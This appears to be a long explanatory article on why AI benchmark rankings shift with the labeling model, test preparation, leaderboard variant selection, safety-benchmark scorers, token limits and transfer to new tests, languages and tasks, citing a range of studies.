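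Researchers reran two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of eight language models. The first was a randomized trial of a reading program with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools. With human graders, the estimated effect on pupils' argumentative writing in social studies was 0.44. The estimate was also positive and statistically significant with each of the eight models, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, which is 84% higher. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human graders', at 0.73, but Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, produced the effect estimate closest to theirs.

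In the second study, Rozenas and Stukal examined economic news on Russian state television. Using labels from crowdsourced workers, they found that reports were more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad, with a difference in probability of about 0.24. Of the eight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B were among those that reproduced a positive and significant result, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave estimates in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half the news items. The model that came closest to the original result on the school essays therefore reversed it on the news.

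Yang and Wang's reanalyses show that the choice of model can change a scientific conclusion, but not that it does so among models with equal benchmark scores. The eight models ranged from about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't show that their scores were similar. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, particularly on a question as subtle as whether a news report credits an official. And if the essay effects are measured in standard deviations, random grading errors would make them smaller, which could account for part of the gap between the models and the human graders.

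*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking company Lenz, reports that five leading models did not all agree on 63% of about 1,000 claims submitted by users. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the models rated each claim on a five-point scale, so a "true" from one model and a "mostly true" from another may count as a disagreement.

Yang and Wang recommend choosing the model before seeing the results where possible, repeating the main analysis with several strong models, and having people label a sample to detect and correct systematic errors. The human labels are especially important because several models can agree and share the same bias.

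## Preparation for the test and the way it is scored

A model can rank first because its developer prepared it better for the test, or because the scoring method or settings happened to suit it. Another model may still be better at the skill the test's designers wanted to measure.

### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term *training on the test task* for practices that draw on knowledge of a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice science questions to the training data because popular benchmarks consist of such questions. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating if deliberate. Training on the task is legitimate and may make a model more useful. But if one developer does much more of it than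 another, their models' scores will reflect that as well as any difference in ability.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how giving every model the same preparation affects rankings. They used 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks on subjects from language to medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training examples and tested it on separate questions, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models in total. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the two model rankings for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

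| Average tau | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two math benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity and the benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 24% of model pairs in opposite order. At 0.76, the figure is 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

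The largest change was on NQ-Open, where models write short answers to factual questions instead of choosing from a list. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th of 61, just below a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters. Afterwards it ranked 14th and the GPT-2 model 57th. The larger model presumably already had the knowledge but hadn't learned to answer in the expected form.

The fine-tuning also restored much of the link between perplexity and benchmark scores. Perplexity before the fine-tuning predicted scores after it well for base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants (average tau of 0.78), but less well for models that have (0.51).

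The rankings after fine-tuning may mostly reflect a general strength that comes with scale, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that each benchmark now measures its own subject better. Benchmarks on different subjects agreed nearly as well as benchmarks on the same subject, and a single factor, which rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%. The largest models in the study were 200 times the size of the smallest. Such a wide range tends to raise agreement, so agreement among models of similar size could be well below 0.76. The range can't explain the improvement, though, since the same models are in both columns. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of problems in fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement in more than a fifth of the models, and the average agreement might be lower if they were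 included.

### The released model and its potential

One objection is that users receive the released model, not a fine-tuned version of it. For someone who will run the model unchanged, good preparation is a real advantage, and a ranking that removes it is less useful.

Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is the right way to tell whether a model is ready for use. They recommend their method as a complement, for people who want to know a model's potential. They also give three reasons not to rely on a direct test that resembles the intended use: benchmarks of the same skill contradict one another, no benchmark matches an application exactly, and many users adapt their models to some degree.

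The last reason is convincing for a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents, or for a developer choosing which of several half-trained models to continue with. The first two are less helpful to someone who won't adapt the model. Contradictory direct rankings are a problem for that person, but ranking fine-tuned models doesn't solve it, because that person will never run those models. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang's blog post on the work, makes the same distinction between what works best immediately and what adapts best to new data.

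The method also costs far more than a direct test. Many benchmarks no longer come with training examples, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so it can't easily be used to rank all the leading systems.

Equal preparation is hard to define, too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. If a dataset helps some models more than others, the choice of dataset could also change their ranking.

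Wang and Heckel propose an alternative that needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example with reinforcement learning. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it when its response matches the one it gives most often. Changing the initial example altered accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1 point. To check that models weren't just adapting to the particular questions, they trained them on half the questions and tested them on both halves, with nearly the same results.

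The researchers then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter math model and to versions of it that others had trained to reason better. In published results, those versions had scored 27 points higher than the original on average. Once all the models had equal practice, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead.

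Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their method is itself a form of reinforcement learning on math problems, much like the training some of the other versions had received, so it may have taught the original model to reason better instead of revealing what it could already do. Either way, someone who downloads the original model gets the lower score until they train it.

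### Choosing the best of many variants

Preparation can also consist of trying many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing the winner. The best-known case concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

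P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Scores are on a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to winning 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers privately tested many variants and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4 and, according to the paper's conference abstract, then published one, which ranked second.

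Meta's entry also differed from the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the downloadable version separately.

Testing many variants raises the published score in two ways. The developer can find a variant that is better at winning votes, and it can pick one that was lucky in the votes it received. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 6 points, roughly what 3,000 votes would give. The highest measured score will on average be about 30 points above the average variant's true score. About 26 of those points are a real difference, and 4 are luck.

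Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect. Their main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while their summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect, objecting that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the same simulation, adds that it mixed the two effects, and argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. That is plausible, since with a standard error of 6 points, the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

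Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the real leaderboard. They first submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. On a crowded leaderboard, even identical models can end up several places apart without any fault in the scoring. They then submitted two variants of a larger model, both strong candidates for release according to internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real.

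The operators are right that new votes will remove the luck, but the real part of the gain will remain. That part is an advantage in winning votes on this leaderboard, and it may not extend to anything else. A developer that tests 20 variants can therefore outrank one that tests a single, slightly better model, and the variant it publishes may not be its best one for coding or factual accuracy. Developers differ in how much they prepare for the leaderboard, even if the rules are the same for all of them. LMArena says that every developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more.

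Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants before release. If votes for a model came in before its public release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers that publish an early score must also confirm in writing that they will release the same model. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but developers can still select variants for their ability to win votes.

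### Training on a leaderboard's prompts

Developers can also train on prompts from the leaderboard, and some receive far more of them than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with public weights received 30% combined. Old prompts are useful preparation because some are submitted again. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

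To measure the benefit of training on leaderboard data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of fine-tuning data that came from the leaderboard. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard's site. A GPT-4o model compared each response with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of leaderboard data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
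|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy trained without leaderboard data came last on ArenaHard and first on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The differences on MMLU are small and don't follow a steady trend, so training on leaderboard data probably did little harm there. It more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but didn't raise MMLU scores.

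LMArena objects that the result can't be applied to its leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard rankings and the leaderboard. That figure describes models in general, but it might not hold for models trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence that training on a site's prompts improves results on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how many places a model would gain with human voters.

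Retiring models from the leaderboard can also change the order. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor's strength stays the same, whatever people ask. But visitors' requests change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two tasks, with most of the early contests on the first task and most of the later ones on the second. Model B usually beat model D on the first task and usually lost to it on the second. When D stopped competing before the shift to the second task, B and C ranked higher, and A and D lower, than when all four kept competing. B's early wins over D still counted, but the later contests between them, most of which B would have lost, never took place.

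### One set of responses, five scorers

Instead of votes or an answer key, tests of whether a model helps with harmful requests usually have another language model judge the responses, following written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied how much the results depend on that judge. They separated each of five popular benchmarks, all with categories of harm based on the usage policies of major AI companies, into its prompts and its *scorer*. The scorer includes the judging model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold for calling a response unsafe.

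They then paired each of the five sets of prompts with each of the five scorers, which gave 25 versions of the test, and ran them on 13 models with public weights. Four were ordinary assistants, three had been modified to stop refusing requests, and six were popular fine-tuned models, some of them tuned for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that response, so differences between scorers on a set of prompts can't come from differences in what the models wrote.

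The table gives the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | Main test for an unsafe response | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Contains specific harmful details | 0.12 |
| HEx-PHI | Complies with a request that breaks the policy (4 or 5 on a 5-point scale) | 0.29 |
| HarmEval | Raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| StrongREJECT | Doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.45 |
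| ForbiddenQuestions | Gives some level of answer | 0.97 |

The same responses look almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe depending on the scorer. The last scorer is also useless for ranking, because it fails nearly every model on nearly every prompt.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they switched scorers but kept the same prompts, and when they switched prompts but kept the same scorer. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. The statistical support for this gap is weak. Scorers mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and a count of eight or more would occur about 29% of the time if the two sources were equally important. A test that also considers the sizes of the differences gave p = 0.05. Several of the models also share a base model, which further weakens the evidence. Khan and Hadfield-Menell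 call the result suggestive. The evidence that the scorer matters a great deal is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than the prompts.

### Which models changed places

To see whether the models' order changed as well, Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer and ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) under each remaining combination.

The ranking was fairly stable at the top and bottom but much less stable in the middle. Two of the three models modified to stop refusing always ranked between 1st and 4th, and Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT always ranked between 11th and 13th. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine places depending on the combination. Llama-Finance-8B and Meditron3, a medical model, each moved across six.

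We would expect some of this in any ranking, since models in the middle often have close neighbors and can move up or down. Fine-tuning for a specialty may add to it if a model becomes more willing to discuss a sensitive subject without giving practical help. The scorers disagreed most about such responses, which include general explanations of how something harmful works and refusals followed by a discussion of the topic. A single benchmark is a poor guide for a buyer trying to choose the safer of two specialized models in the middle of the list.

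### Agreement by type of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether benchmarks agree about particular types of harm. If privacy scores measure how a model handles privacy, then the privacy rankings from two benchmarks should be more alike than the privacy and fraud rankings from a single benchmark. The table compares the two kinds of agreement using Spearman's rho.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
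|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories pass the test, but by margins too small to mean much with 13 models. The last three categories (privacy, political campaigning and hate) differ more clearly from the rest, in that the choice of benchmark matters more than the type of harm being measured. This is probably because fraud and malware are fairly concrete, while the acceptability of a response about politics or privacy may depend on its purpose and context.

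The high values in the upper rows don't show that benchmarks can distinguish one concrete harm from another, since rankings for different harms were just as similar. The choice of models probably contributed to this. A model that never refuses will rank as unsafe in every category, so including three models modified to refuse less would raise most of the correlations. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and prompts under the same name may cover different things.

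### Limits on the length of answers

Even with the same models, questions and scorer, the ranking can depend on how much the models are allowed to write. Language models often work through a problem in text before answering, and whoever runs the test sets a maximum number of tokens. A model that reaches the limit before answering usually gets no credit.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models with public weights at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They used 1,319 grade-school math problems (GSM8K), 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). These are the top two models at some of the limits:

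| Test | Token limit | First | Second | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes |
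| GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

The clearest reversal is on GSM8K, where LLaMA-3.3 70B led by 14 points at 256 tokens but was third at 4,096, with about 78%. On the other two tests, GPT-OSS 20B's lead at the highest limit could easily be due to chance. LLaMA-3 8B came first on the science questions at 512 tokens, but it scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so its lead is little evidence that it knows science.

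Much of the effect comes from answers that the limit cut off. Even at the highest limit, 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out of space on 60% of the science questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore repeated the comparison at that limit on only the questions that all four models had finished. GPT-OSS 20B still led on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, but Qwen-3 32B moved into first place on MATH-500. Because this comparison covers only the highest limit, it doesn't show that the models would change places at lower limits if every answer were complete.

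The study also reports 1,193 cases in which a model finished a correct answer under one limit and a wrong answer under a higher one. Guedes de Souza and Panisson call this overthinking, but the differences more likely arose in the online services that ran the models, which don't always produce identical output for identical input. The prompts didn't mention the limit, and the models always chose their most probable next token, so a model that finishes within 512 tokens should write exactly the same answer when the limit is 4,096. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three different services, accounted for 712 of the cases. If the services did cause the differences, the choice of service is another setting that can affect scores.

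Guedes de Souza and Panisson deliberately left out models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which do much of their reasoning before the visible answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports similar tests on six newer reasoning models, including Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.6-Plus, with limits from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and one so high that it had no practical effect. Accuracy fell substantially as the limits tightened, and some models lost much more than others. How well a model kept its accuracy depended more on how few tokens it used without a limit than on how accurate it was without one. A company that must keep answers short to control costs should therefore compare models under its own limit, because the limit may change which model is most accurate.

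## How well benchmark rankings predict performance elsewhere

People usually use a ranking to predict how models will do on reworded questions, on a newer test, in another language, on a related task or with ordinary users. Scores tend to change even when the new test is close to the original. Rankings often stay much the same after small changes, but they become less reliable when the new task needs different skills or when the models are close in overall strength.

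### Repeated tries

The smallest change from a benchmark is to ask the same question again, or a close variant of it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

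Single-try accuracy is the share of correct answers. A stricter score, family consistency, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of a model's six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of the six, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A single mistake in a family's 24 answers therefore lowers accuracy to 96% but consistency to 33%.

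These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Every model scores lower on consistency than on accuracy, and the gaps between models are much wider on consistency, but the two rankings are nearly the same. Only 2 of the 153 pairs among the 18 models switch places. The rankings agree partly because both scores come from the same answers, and more mistakes nearly always mean lower consistency.

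Consistency falls less when a model's mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 91.2% chance of success on every try at every question, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 23% of the time. It actually does so 63% of the time because many of its mistakes fell on the same few questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

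The table shows results at each model's highest reasoning setting, but the order is less stable when the models reason less before answering. GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads at the highest setting, loses at least 18 points of consistency at low effort and falls to about 74% or less. It would then rank below Gemini 4 Neon, which stays at about 87%, and the older GPT-6 Astra, which falls only from 83.4% to 80.9%.

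A model's rank also depends on the type of question. Gemini 4 Hydrogen ties for fifth place on the 40 mathematical and rule-following families but comes 12th on the 51 visual ones. The exact places are uncertain with so few families, but its consistency is 93% on the mathematical and rule-following families and 48% on the visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. The test therefore has a higher proportion of questions that confuse models than everyday use does, so none of these figures is an everyday error rate.

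A different measure of reliability can give a very different order. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* ranks customer-service agents by how well they maintain their accuracy when something goes wrong or the wording of a request changes. An agent with 58.8% accuracy ranks ninth, while one with 35.6% ranks second despite failing nearly two-thirds of its tasks. Someone choosing an agent would need to know both its robustness and its accuracy.

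### Reworded questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording alone. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and gave the original and reworded questions to 34 models.

Most models scored lower on the new wordings, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. But Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 5% of pairs of models changed order.

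Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had memorized some of the original questions, because the drop tended to be more common on older benchmarks. That trend was not statistically significant, however. The rewriting may also have caused some of the drop, since an automatic paraphrase can make a question less clear. Either problem could lower most models' scores without changing their ranking much.

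The high tau is also partly due to the choice of models. Their average accuracy ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. The six weakest had almost identical scores on each benchmark, as if they always picked the same option. Rewording the questions is unlikely to move such a model above one that can answer them.

Rewording a benchmark can still change how it ranks models. Gevers and Daelemans compared four commonsense benchmarks with a revised version of each, two filtered and two paraphrased. Three of the revised versions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The fourth, WinoWhat, paraphrases WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. WinoWhat's ranking agreed less well with those of WinoGrande and the other benchmarks.

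### Successor tests and new data

Scores can fall much further on a new test of the same ability. Paul (2026) reports in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that scores fell from 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. On real programming tasks, they fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but the ranking stayed the same.

Paul argues that a claim about how models rank needs only a reliable test, while a claim about their capability needs evidence that the result generalizes beyond the test. A report of "95% on Benchmark X" mixes the two. This distinction explains how a ranking can hold even when the scores behind it do not. But a ranking from a reliable test may still not hold on another test, since two perfectly reliable tests can measure different things.

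Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are so close to zero that models' scores can barely differ, and a few lucky successes could decide which model ranks first. Scores on SWE-bench Pro can differ more, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so a score of 77.8% probably includes some passes on broken tasks. The 16-point drop is therefore a poor measure of how much harder the new test is.

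Earlier work on images found the same general pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar data and on data from new sources. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the models that were more accurate on the familiar data were usually more accurate on the new data too. Exceptions included some artificially corrupted images and a set of medical images from different hospitals. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) introduced a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different categories and noisier labels. Well-known model designs trained on it from scratch ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because the models were trained from scratch, this result doesn't show that a model already trained on one dataset will keep its rank on another.

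A benchmark's ranking of models can carry over to other texts even when its scores do not. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) used 62,899 documents, written by language models on set subjects, to rank 24 models that turn text into numbers for sorting and searching. The ranking correlated at 0.87 with the ranking on passages from real books and at 0.77 with the ranking on library catalog records, but the scores themselves did not carry over.

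One reason is that the artificial documents contained more clues. The subject's name appeared in the first 200 words of 19% of them, compared with 6% of the passages from real books. When Bommarito deleted such words, scores fell by about 3.4 points on the artificial documents and 1.2 on the real passages. For both kinds of text, the rankings before and after the deletion had a correlation of 0.99. The clues had raised nearly all the models' scores without changing their order much.

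A benchmark flaw that helps some models more than others can change their ranking. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. The experiment that gave every model equal preparation is an example.

### Other languages

Developers often test models in other languages by translating an English benchmark. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ranks models in the same order as exams and quizzes originally written in the language. It compared the two rankings for 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using machine-translated versions of MMLU.

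| Native test | Language | Tau with translated MMLU | Models shared by both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and professional exams) | Swedish | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish Citizen Test | Danish | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | Estonian | 0.72 | 3 |
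| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 0.51 | 3 |

About 5% of model pairs are in opposite order on the two tests when tau is 0.89, and about 24% when it is 0.51. Agreement was highest on exams that cover the same school subjects as MMLU and lowest on SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events.

The low figure for SwedishFacts may reflect its format as well as its local content, since it is the only test in the table on which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Multiple-choice questions about Sweden, or open-ended questions on general subjects, would help separate the two explanations. Agreement on the Estonian part of INCLUDE may be low partly because it has only 224 questions.

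A ranking can also stay the same at the top while changing further down. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including one in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. In every language, GPT-5.4 came first, Claude Opus 4.8 second and the small model Apertus-1.5-8B last.

The order in between varied. GLM-5.2 was third in 22 of the 30 languages. Gemma-4-26B was eighth in English but fourth in Serbian, ahead of four models that had beaten it in English. The top two were on average 10 points apart, and the second was 16 points ahead of the third. The average gaps between the next five models were 3 to 6 points, so a small change in scores could reorder them. Each model ran only once in each language, so chance may also explain some of the changes in order.

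### The general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. When researchers analyze many benchmarks together, they often find that a single *general factor* accounts for much of the difference between models' scores. This factor was especially strong in the experiment that gave models equal preparation. It is a statistical summary of what the scores have in common, so it need not correspond to one ability. Larger size, more training data and better training can all raise a model's score on it.

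A general factor can make an unrelated test look predictive. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is

score = g + s

where g is the model's general strength, with a standard deviation of 1, and s is its skill at that particular test, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two skills are independent of each other and of g. The correlation between the scores is then

1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

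A ranking of models on a geometry test would predict their ranking on a French poetry test well, even though a special talent for geometry doesn't help with poetry.

Now suppose a buyer compares only leading models, whose general strength has a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation falls to 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.26. This is the same range restriction that makes rankings disagree more among the best models. A benchmark that can tell strong models from weak ones can therefore be nearly useless for choosing among the strong ones.

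Something like this may have happened in Bommarito's study. All 24 models ranked in similar order whether the artificial documents were sorted by subject or by literary form, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two rankings. Among the first nine models tested, which were all small, the correlation was only 0.45. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, so chance could also explain the difference.

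Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much a model's translated MMLU score helps predict its score on a native exam once its general strength is known. They first predicted each model's exam score from its size and its result on a reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation in exam scores the prediction explained.

| Native test | Additional variation accounted for (percentage points) | Strength of evidence |
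|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 12.8 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 7.6 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 5.9 | Marginal |
| NRK-Quiz | 4.1 | Robust |
| SwedishFacts | 3.5 | None |
| Exam-ET | 2.4 | Robust |
| Danish Citizen Test | 0.9 | Marginal |

Adding a variable never worsens the fit, so the values in the middle column can't be negative, and SwedishFacts can show 3.5 points there without any real evidence of a contribution. Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust only if it was statistically significant, the direction of the effect was clear when they resampled the models, and the result held when they removed each of 17 model families in turn.

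Exam-ET and Skolprov have nearly equal tau values in the earlier table, 0.88 and 0.89, but translated MMLU explained much more additional variation in Skolprov scores. Model size and reading ability already accounted for 95% of the variation in Exam-ET scores, which left little for translated MMLU to explain. The Danish Citizen Test had a tau of 0.82, but translated MMLU added less than one point to the variation explained.

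These controls are rough because two models of the same size can differ greatly in general strength. Some of the contribution credited to translated MMLU may therefore still reflect general strength. Thellmann and colleagues also controlled for each model's score on English MMLU, and translated MMLU still contributed significantly for every native test except SwedishFacts.

If general strength makes a model good at the job a buyer has in mind, any test that measures that strength will help the buyer choose, whatever the test's subject. But the buyer would be mistaken to treat a high score on a geometry test as evidence of a particular talent for geometry, and to pay more for it.

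### Related tasks

A model's rank on a benchmark can differ from its rank on another task that seems to need the same ability. When Gevers and Daelemans compared commonsense benchmarks with tasks that need everyday knowledge, models' ranks differed by six places on average.

The benchmark rankings were not much better than chance at predicting the task rankings. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, a model shifts by (n² − 1)/(3n) places on average, or 7.7 places for 23 models. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task had, on average, little more than one model in common.

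But the correlations behind that average varied widely between tasks. Model rankings on WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with rankings on False Beliefs, which tests whether a model can track what a person wrongly believes. Results on TRIP, which is about the physical consequences of actions, were also fairly predictable. On a task about what speakers imply without saying, several correlations were negative, so models that did better on those benchmarks tended to do worse on the task.

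To find out how much of this reflected general ability, Gevers and Daelemans added three control tests, covering grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic. The mathematics and logic test also predicted performance on False Beliefs, and the grammar test also predicted accuracy on a task about the timing of events in conversations. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and the control tests, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. However, with only 23 models and so many controls, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

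A second analysis was more favorable to the benchmarks. The researchers fitted an equation to five of the six model families and used it to predict the results of the sixth, repeating this for each family. For False Beliefs, an equation using only size and the control tests predicted worse than guessing the average result for every model. With the commonsense benchmarks added, it accounted for 48% of the variation in accuracy. For TRIP, adding the benchmarks raised the figure from 4% to 45%. The benchmarks therefore contained some information about these two tasks that the controls lacked.

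A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Overall, benchmarks agreed less well with tasks from their own area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other areas.

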